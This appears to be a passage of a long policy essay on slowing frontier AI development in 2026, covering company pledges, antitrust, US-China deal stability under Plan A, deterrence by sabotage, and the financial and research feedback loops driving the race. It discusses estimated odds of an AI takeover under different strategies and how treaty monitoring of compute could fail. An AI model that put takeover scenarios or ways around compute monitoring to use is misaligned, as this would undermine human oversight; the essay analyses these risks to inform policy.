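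Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports two further conditions, that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Liability can reduce the incentive to race because it makes a developer pay for some of the damage that would otherwise fall on others. It can't make a developer pay for the largest disasters, because no company would have enough money.

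A law is needed partly because of antitrust rules. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release better products later looks much like an agreement to limit output. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

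Each developer can still choose a slower pace on its own and say so publicly, and others can respond. Congress could also set a speed limit, which would not be an agreement between competitors. But the companies would take a legal risk if they met and agreed on a common date for the next generation of models, though this would be the quickest way out of a stag hunt.

Congress may be more willing to act in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. But Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and could veto a bill.

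### The race to the top

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns about frontier models while his company builds them. He justifies this with what the second essay calls a *race to the top*. He argues that if a company works carefully and still succeeds, it shows that careful work is possible, and competition pushes other companies to copy it.

Amodei gives an example from hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that after a few of these conversations, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

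Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing from the same premises that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their practices. He thinks this does more harm than good if even the best practices on offer are far from good enough. He adds that a company can set an example without leading, which Amodei partly accepts. The hiring signal may also be misleading, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it values.

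The mechanism probably works much better for some practices than for others. A company loses little of its lead by publishing a safety technique or admitting an evaluator, and a rival that copies it gives up little to improve its reputation. But slowing down reduces the lead that makes others want to copy the company. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint spreads, but only to a limited extent. Anthropic's record fits this. The White House accord calls on all six companies to accept outside evaluation of a kind Anthropic had already promised, but the accord's waiting period is at least two months shorter than the top of the range Anthropic's chief executive recommended.

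### Earlier promises that gave way

Developers have promised restraint before. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. By the Paris AI summit of February 2025, more than 16 frontier companies had committed to safety plans.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon revised their safety policies to account for competition. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause has conditions, including that OpenAI publicly acknowledge the change. Anthropic had originally promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In the third version of its policy, in February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause alone and separated the measures it would take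 by itself from stricter ones it wanted the whole industry to adopt. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

Both companies had made their caution depend on what rivals did. This is sensible for a single company but dangerous when they all do it, because the least careful developer can lower the standard for the rest. Still, a policy's wording does not determine what a company will do. Anthropic unilaterally postponed a training run nine months after it dropped its promise to pause alone.

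### Who gains from a slower pace

Dave Karpf, who has long studied the public writings of technology executives, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals when the first essay appeared, and that Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way.

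Karpf's most concrete objection concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the AI company's own staff earn will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects a relationship more like the one between the energy company Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed.

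METR's first results give some support to both sides. METR reported that a company calling for a slowdown had roughly doubled its own speed, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to announce. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

The charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less convincing after the second essay, which asks for binding law, stronger state rules and full liability. A legal waiting period would also most set back the developer whose new models do most to speed up its research, which may well be Anthropic. The argument that the proposals favor incumbents is stronger. Outside auditors, evaluators and board committees are a small expense for a company worth a trillion dollars and a large one for a newcomer. A shared limit on the pace of development would also tend to preserve companies' current ranking, and Amodei lists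 as an advantage that developers could slow down together without giving up their commercial position.

This objection is about who holds power, and it could be correct even if pacing makes AI much safer. If there were fewer frontier developers, they might race less hard, judging by Gan's numbers, but a handful of executives might also gain more control over everyone else's future. Karpf proposes that public authorities enforce the rules and hold companies liable, so that the companies do not design their own supervision.

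### How to recognise a real slowdown

So far, the evidence fits unchanged incentives better than a second equilibrium, in which developers would hold back because they expected each other to do the same. Developers do seem readier to interrupt their work than in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause and no leading developer stopped. In 2026, OpenAI paused twice, six companies signed an accord, and Anthropic postponed a training run although no accident had prompted it. But OpenAI paused to make repairs, Anthropic's measures are small enough to maintain regardless of what its rivals do, and none of these steps required a company to trust a competitor.

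Companies could release fewer models without slowing development. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the computing power that customers no longer use could go into research. A pause in releases might even speed up the part of the race that worries Amodei most.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability come into existence. This suggests a better test. Evaluators could fix a capability level in advance, collect forecasts of when developers will reach it, and check whether they reach it later than forecast, counting internal models. Something else, such as a chip shortage, might still explain a delay, so evaluators would also need to confirm that the company could have gone faster.

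The share of research that AI does by itself is another useful measure. A group of 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and scientists from the leading companies, wants developers to report how far they have automated research and development. 정 (2026) reports in the Korean article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* that they also want supervisors stationed inside the companies, and a way to reduce or halt development when a company fails to meet safety standards. If Anthropic's figure of 26 percent levelled off while its models kept getting better at research, the company would be choosing not to use an advantage.

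Anthropic says it will postpone its next training run again if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. Waiting is easier for a company in the lead, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the rankings when the second essay appeared. Another postponement would mean much more if OpenAI or Google had taken first place by then. It would also mean much more if one of them, once ahead, adopted a waiting period instead of using Anthropic's delay to extend its lead.

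## Whether an agreed slowdown between the United States and China would hold

The company pledges of autumn 2026 did not cover Chinese developers, and the usual argument against an American slowdown is fear of China. A deal between the two governments would address that fear, but the agreed slowdown could also break down. How bad the present path looks depends partly on how long such a slowdown would last.

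### What states add to the race

A state that falls behind in AI may fear that its rival will soon be able to dominate it militarily, whereas a company that falls behind loses customers. States can also hurt each other in ways companies can't, by cutting off chips, breaking into data centres or bombing them. No higher authority can enforce an agreement between states. Congress could fine an American developer for breaking a limit on the pace of AI development, but only other states could punish the United States for breaking a treaty.

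The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese developers have partly got around this by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to chips abroad.

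Export controls can help or hinder a deal. IFP, an American think tank, recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines to give the United States more time and leverage. It also wants the United States to work with China on guidelines for rapid AI progress and on ways to verify an agreement. A lead gives the United States something to trade, but Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would see a deal as containment if it preserved a decisive American advantage.

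### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other state gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. On average they receive:

First state: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

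Second state: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the AI has an even chance of being safe, I = 1 and D = 10. The first state gets 0.5V − 6 and the second gets −5, so coming first is better than coming second when V is above 2. The expected loss from catastrophe is 5 for both states and cancels out of the comparison, so the threshold would still be 2 if D were 1,000.

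Going first is profitable in itself only if V is above 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the *suicide region*. At V = 8, for example, the first state expects to lose 2 and the second 5, so each hurries to go first and lose less. If D rises to 100, the region extends from 2 to 102.

The problem gets worse if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own AI is 50 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 40 percent. With D = 10, the threshold then falls from 2 to zero, and the more a state fears catastrophe, the more it wants to go first. Tan therefore doubts that a serious but survivable accident would slow the race.

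These results depend on comparing going first only with coming second. Tan justifies this by assuming that the race is already under way and the rival will go ahead. If both states might hold back, D matters again. At V = 8 and D = 10, a state that waits loses 5 if its rival deploys and nothing if nobody does, so it should deploy only if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is above 40 percent. At D = 100, that threshold rises to 94 percent. So when restraint is possible, the suicide region is a stag hunt, and a larger danger makes it easier for both to wait.

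The result also depends on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize. In the example with D = 10, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached 22. The two states would also wait that long if the one that finished second were guaranteed about 45 percent of the prize.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, works out in detail how the two countries could stop racing. Its recommended scenario, Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the timetable:

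- **2029:** The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops. People can still use existing models.
- **2030:** Research resumes, almost all of it in public, and most of the world has joined.
- **2035:** AI matches the best human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable while they work on alignment.
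- **2040:** Regulators allow a careful advance towards superintelligence.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, argues that China might agree to a slowdown because it shares many of the United States' worries about AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

The deal relies on controlling chips, because only a few factories can make advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Declarations would start with companies that had bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million, and within a year would cover every company with more than about 2,800. Under the permanent rules listed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission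 to resell chips.

The chips would then go to licensed data centres, where each country could check what the other was doing. In the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars. Building it in time may be harder than paying for it. Friedman notes that, by the project's assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet and core work on them has not started or is behind schedule.

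Some chips would escape inspection. Astral Codex Ten says inspectors might miss 1.5 percent, and reports the project's calculation that a secret programme would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, is less reassuring. It puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 percent.

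The same essay cites a larger risk, a roughly 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6.7 percent a year, and the deal would have a 47 percent chance of surviving intact from 2029 to 2040. Among arms control precedents, the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

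Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared the plan with other American strategies, as Hamamoto reports:

| Strategy | Time from automated coding to AI that could seize control | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Sabotaging China's projects | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
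| Leading developer slows down | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| Racing | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

These are guesses by people who favour the plan, and Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures. Still, even these supporters think the plan is unlikely to happen and could fail.

### What happens if the deal breaks down

Plan A lets computing power grow but holds back better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this makes a later race much more dangerous. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. At that rate, self-improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two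 weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The plan proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its chips rather than let its rival seize them. Both would then fall back on reserves set aside in proportion to what they had before the deal. The chips would also need regular coded permission from the other country to keep working.

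Forethought doubts that either country could detect a violation and respond within days, but its main concern is whether the country would be willing to respond. If the United States cheated and China retaliated as threatened, both countries would lose their data centres and most of their chip factories and robots. The American project may already have copied its best model to a safe location. China would also be weaker relative to the United States, because its computing power would fall from roughly half of America's to a tenth. China might therefore prefer to keep its data centres and race.

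The alternative would be to stop building data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that limiting computing power would be easier to enforce. But better algorithms can leak to secret projects and may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought leans towards starting this way, since governments can add data centres later but will be reluctant to destroy valuable ones.

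A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would delay superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. It acknowledges that verification could leak secrets and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Plan A expresses sympathy for a halt but says that even a well-run one could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

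Friedman objects to Plan A on political grounds. The plan attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. It also needs an American president who can direct private companies as China's government does, and a Chinese government as open to auditors as an American company. Better monitoring can't solve these problems, because it shows whether a country is keeping to a deal but doesn't give that country a reason to want one. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

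### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of restraint that needs no treaty, which they called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, whether by covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, by striking its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

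Unlike catastrophe in Tan's model, sabotage hurts only the state that races, so the harm doesn't cancel out. At V = 8 in the example above, going first is worth 3 more than coming second, so the threat of sabotage would remove the reason to hurry if it lowered the first state's expected payoff by more than 3.

The threat of attack depends on rivals recognising a bid for dominance. AI research advances in many small steps, and nothing marks the model that turns a commercial lead into a military one. States will attack ordinary companies if they set the threshold for attacking too low, and may have only days left to act if they set it too high. An attack on a data centre can't destroy a copy of the model stored elsewhere, so it may only delay the project.

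The other danger is war. *AI 2040* includes a scenario in which the United States sabotages Chinese projects to extend its lead. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AI and risking war. That policy is more one-sided than mutual deterrence, but a state under attack may not see the difference. Friedman raises a similar concern about Plan A's exposed data centres, that in a crisis each government might strike first or destroy its chips after a false alarm.

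Deterrence is easier to start than Plan A, because neither side has to admit inspectors or share its research. But it leaves both sides racing toward a threshold that nobody has defined, and it does nothing to make AI below that threshold safer.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have so far agreed on ways to talk about AI, but not on limits to it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported on 21 September that the two governments had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the governments agreed during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week to set up a communication channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

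*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of…* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

Britain wants to involve more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Like the White House accord, it could establish habits that a stricter agreement would need, but it does not include a limit on the speed of AI development.

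### Would China race anyway?

The claim that China would race whatever the United States did combines several premises, and the evidence for them differs.

China's published plans give little support to the idea that its government wants to be the first to build superintelligence, since they concentrate on spreading AI through the economy. Friedman replies that the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security and to modernising its army. That is a good reason to expect China to keep developing AI, but China could want its own AI without wanting to win a race to superintelligence. Friedman himself thinks Chinese leaders might prefer a less capable system that they fully control.

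*Chinese developers could keep up the pace if American ones slowed down.* This is the weakest premise. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. One reason is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Moonshot's reported dependence on foreign data centres also supports this view. Chinese developers would still advance, since Moonshot's Kimi beat Google's leading model on a test of office work in October, and export controls give them a reason to develop their own chips. But they would probably advance more slowly than they do now.

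China's interest in an enforced tie suggests that it might sign a deal, but whether it would comply is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win in its scenario below 10 percent, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader objected on the group's blog that China would gain from slowing America down even if its secret project failed. The objection is fair, but it applies to any deal in which one side is ahead. China also has as much reason to doubt the United States. In one of *AI 2040*'s other scenarios, a deal fails because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

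The claim that the United States should race if China does doesn't follow from the other premises, because racing can harm a country more than losing its lead. Lifland estimates a 45 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover with domestic regulation alone and a 25 percent chance with an all-out race. Both estimates assume that China makes no promises. Forethought gives a serious reason for racing, which is that a decisive Chinese advantage would likely lead to a single global dictator. How far the United States can safely slow down alone therefore depends on the size of its lead, which it could use up only once.

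Together, the premises support the modest claim that China would keep developing AI without a deal. They don't show that it would move as fast as before or reject every agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would test the claim without requiring the United States to give up much.

### What a lasting agreement would need

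A country will keep to an agreement if it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Let c be the chance that the other side detects the cheating, still has time to respond and chooses to do so. If the country would gain G by cheating successfully and lose P if punished, it expects a net loss from cheating when c × P is greater than (1 − c) × G.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of detecting a violation is 90 percent, the chance of detecting it in time is 80 percent, and the chance that the other side then acts is 50 percent. The product is c = 0.36, so the loss from punishment has to be about 1.8 times the gain from cheating. If better inspections detected 99 percent of violations, the loss would still have to be about 1.5 times the gain. If detection stayed at 90 percent but the other side were 90 percent likely to act, the loss would need to be only about half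 the gain. If Forethought is right about the will to punish, monitoring technology alone won't make the deal hold.

Detection still has to come first. IFP proposes testing verification tools in a fully verifiable data centre, which would be useful even without a deal. Detection also gets harder with time. Astral Codex Ten notes that once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer find every project.

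The more computing power a cheater could use, the less time the other government would have to respond. If AI self-improvement takes a year, that government can spend a month checking its evidence and consulting its allies, but if it takes two weeks, a month is too long. This is a reason to limit the number of chips, at least until both countries have tested their monitoring.

Governments can reduce the gain from cheating instead of increasing the punishment. Public research would reduce a secret project's head start, and a guaranteed share of the benefits would make countries less afraid of coming second. Tan warns that without such a guarantee, a country that learns through monitoring that its rival is close to winning may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

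Punishment must also be slow enough to avoid mistakes. A government that sees a suspicious training run needs to find out whether the cause is cheating, an accident or a faulty sensor before it destroys anything. The September incident channel could help if the agreement leaves enough time to use it.

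## What keeps the present path going, and what could stop it abruptly

Two feedback loops, one involving money and computing power and the other involving research, will keep AI development moving nearly as fast as it can unless governments agree on a limit and enforce it. Each loop has a weak point whose failure could turn growth into contraction.

### Money buys compute, and compute earns money

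A developer spends much of the money it gets from customers and investors on compute. More compute lets it train better models and serve more people. Better models bring in more revenue, and investors pay for more compute because they see revenue growing.

This loop has been moving very fast at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion from July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research nonprofit Epoch AI, puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs for the same three months at nearly $10 billion. Those costs have grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

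The link from better models to more revenue is the weak one. Developers sign contracts for chips and data centres years before customers pay to use them. If revenue falls short, developers still owe the money, and investors who were counting on growth become less willing to cover the gap. A developer in this position has to cut its research, so its next model improves less and more customers leave. Failures in the other links do less damage. A data centre that opens six months late delays growth, but it doesn't drive customers and investors away at the same time.

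Falling prices strain this link. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. If prices fell as fast as costs, a developer that offered only last year's performance would have to sell thirteen times as much of it to earn the same revenue. Developers therefore need to keep selling work that older models can't do, which gives them a reason to race even when no rival is about to overtake them.

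### AI speeds up the research that improves AI

In the second loop, better models do more of the research, which leads to better algorithms and, in turn, better models. This loop needs less new money than the first because a company can reuse an algorithm at almost no cost once somebody has found it.

This loop speeds up only if each generation of models accelerates research by more than the research gets harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next equally large improvement takes 1.3 times as much work. Each generation then takes about 0.87 times as long as the last (1.3/1.5), so if the first takes six months, the sixth takes about three. If the next improvement instead takes 1.8 times as much work, each generation takes 1.2 times as long as the last, and the sixth takes about fifteen months.

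So the link from better models to faster research matters most here. If it failed, yearly gains would shrink, but models would not get worse, because researchers would keep the algorithms they had already found. Only the first loop could cause a contraction, with fewer chips in use than the year before.

The second loop may also depend on the first. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so growing compute may account for part of what looks like algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months and compute doesn't grow enough between measurements to distort them much. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that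 would settle the question.

Anthropic's disclosures of 4 December suggest that the second loop could advance far without bigger training runs. Kaplan argues that a developer with no limits on its internal research might stay at the frontier without ever training a model on more than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, expects that progress may even speed up without much larger runs as AI does more of the work on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

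Developers still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, which is why Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource of all. The disclosure also covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more compute, as a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion, points out. OpenAI seems to have taken a compute-heavy route. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model in its chart.

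### Three kinds of wall

To *hit the wall* is to continue on the same path until a limit or a disaster stops it abruptly. (Under slow correction, people would change course along the way.) Three different things could do this, and people inside the companies would notice different signs beforehand:

- *Progress stalls.* Extra compute and research no longer produce much better models. Insiders would see each new model gain less than they had forecast, on tests that still leave room to improve.
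- *Money or inputs run short.* Developers know how to build better models but can't get enough cash, chips, electricity or training data. Insiders would see compute prices rising, data centres opening late and lenders asking for higher interest.
- *A disaster forces a halt.* Insiders would see near misses becoming more serious, possibly in the same months as record revenue and record test scores.

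Only the first, and perhaps a slow shortage of inputs, can show up in advance on a chart of AI capabilities. The chart can rise steeply right up to a financial crash or a catastrophe.

### Is progress stalling?

Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out in September. At 14 points a year, a gain of that size should take a little over four months. The November *Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend but cautions that it is "just one data point".

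Anthropic's unreleased models also show continued improvement. According to 机器之心, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the company's own version of the index, and an internal model from November scores 186.3. That gap is wider than the one between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The internal model also has a lower pretraining loss, at 0.225 compared with 0.237. Anthropic's models were therefore still improving in November, so a stall in progress can't have been what worried its researchers then.

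The same data show how a plateau in one training method can be mistaken for the end of progress in AI. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index because reinforcement learning had improved. In November 2024, journalists correctly reported that OpenAI's next large model was a disappointment, but they were wrong that scaling was running out. OpenAI released that model as GPT-4.5. It beat the company's o3 on pretraining loss but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3, which had been trained with much more reinforcement learning.

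Earlier predictions did no better. Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, though his complaint that such models are unreliable has held up much better than the title. Forecasters who expected steady progress mostly underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own guess that AI would reach 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

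While some forecasts were too low, the scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, put the actual pace at about 65 percent of the predicted one, and later at about 75 percent. A run of failed predictions that AI would reach a limit is also weak evidence of how far away a real limit is, since every such prediction fails until one comes true.

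One better reason for doubt than the forecasting record is that the recent speed may come from a single invention. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) breaks the trend down by company. The rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither company has sped up twice. On this view, Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, and AI's help with research may have contributed little to its acceleration.

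This conflicts with METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's current acceleration. METR saw internal data that the comment's author did not, so its estimate deserves more weight. Which explanation is right affects the risk of a stall, because the gains from one training method will probably run out at some point, while AI that helps build better AI could keep finding new ones.

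Benchmarks may also overstate how useful the models are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that benchmark trends imply AI can do with internal data from two developers. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark figure is 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google measured in its own. Hong (2026) also describes, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index at the time. If test scores keep rising but the models become little more useful to paying customers, the first loop could fail.

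Outsiders might recognise a stall in AI progress only several months after it began, because progress is hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so a bend in the curve of progress may reflect the tests more than the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

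Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, took a middle position in January 2026. He told the Guardian that he saw "a clear possibility" of AI running into a difficulty that nobody foresees and nobody quickly solves, but he called this an unlikely, "minority scenario" (Milmo, *‘We could hit a wall’*). Eleven months later, a stall in the near future looks even less likely. We have learned less about the more distant future, because an unforeseen difficulty would not show up in the trend.

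A stall in AI progress would slow the race without ending it. Followers would catch up with the leaders, and companies would compete on price, reliability and products. Pacing development might also become easier, since a developer that held back would give up less. The greater danger to the companies is financial. Bengio warns that a stall could cause a crash, because many of the people investing trillions expect progress to continue at its current pace.

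### Could the money run out?

Anthropic's third quarter contains some of the signs one would expect before a shortage of money, but in a mild form. Revenue growth slowed to 47 percent over the previous quarter, from 144 percent the quarter before. An operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that the company mainly blames compute it bought at short notice, which costs far more than compute under its long contracts. It also counted $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and pay in shares, Anthropic made a profit of 15 percent of revenue, compared with 19 percent a quarter earlier. (The net loss of $23.3 billion looks alarming, but most of it is an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

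Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still multiply Anthropic's revenue by 4.7 over a year, slightly more than the fourfold yearly growth in its spending on compute. If revenue grew by less than about 41 percent a quarter, compute would take a growing share of it. That share was a little under 60 percent in the third quarter, and it would exceed 80 percent within a year if quarterly growth fell to 30 percent while spending continued to quadruple every year. Anthropic could avoid this by spending less, but that would mean slowing down.

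Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That equals thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

Only $70 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the end of September, before its November share sale, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it is in little danger of running out of money in 2027. If, for illustration, the other $825 billion fell due evenly over the following ten years, Anthropic would owe more each year than its current annual revenue,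 before paying its employees. Revenue growth of 10 percent a quarter for a year would cover that sum, with little to spare. The commitments look safe if AI keeps spreading through the economy at anything like its present speed, but ruinous if revenue stops growing soon.

The wider industry is making the same bet. Milmo cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that companies will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres by 2028. The cash flow of companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft would cover about half, and much of the rest has to come from lenders. JP Morgan estimates that AI-related companies already account for about 15 percent of investment-grade corporate debt in the United States, more than the banks. Revenue has so far beaten most forecasts. Superforecasters, who have exceptional prediction records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a yearly rate of $90 billion by the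 end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But the only forecast that Todd suspects was too optimistic is also about revenue, which it put at $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of the year.

A shortage of chips, power or data would work differently, because even confident investors cannot build a chip factory quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the sixfold growth of 2023. The high price of short-term compute suggests that supply is already tight. Data is a less urgent limit, judging by how quickly Anthropic's pretraining loss fell in 2026. A gradual shortage would only slow everyone down, but an abrupt one would need a shock such as a war that cut off chip factories. China would suffer more from such a shock than the United States, according to research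 that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief* for October.

### What the telecoms crash left behind

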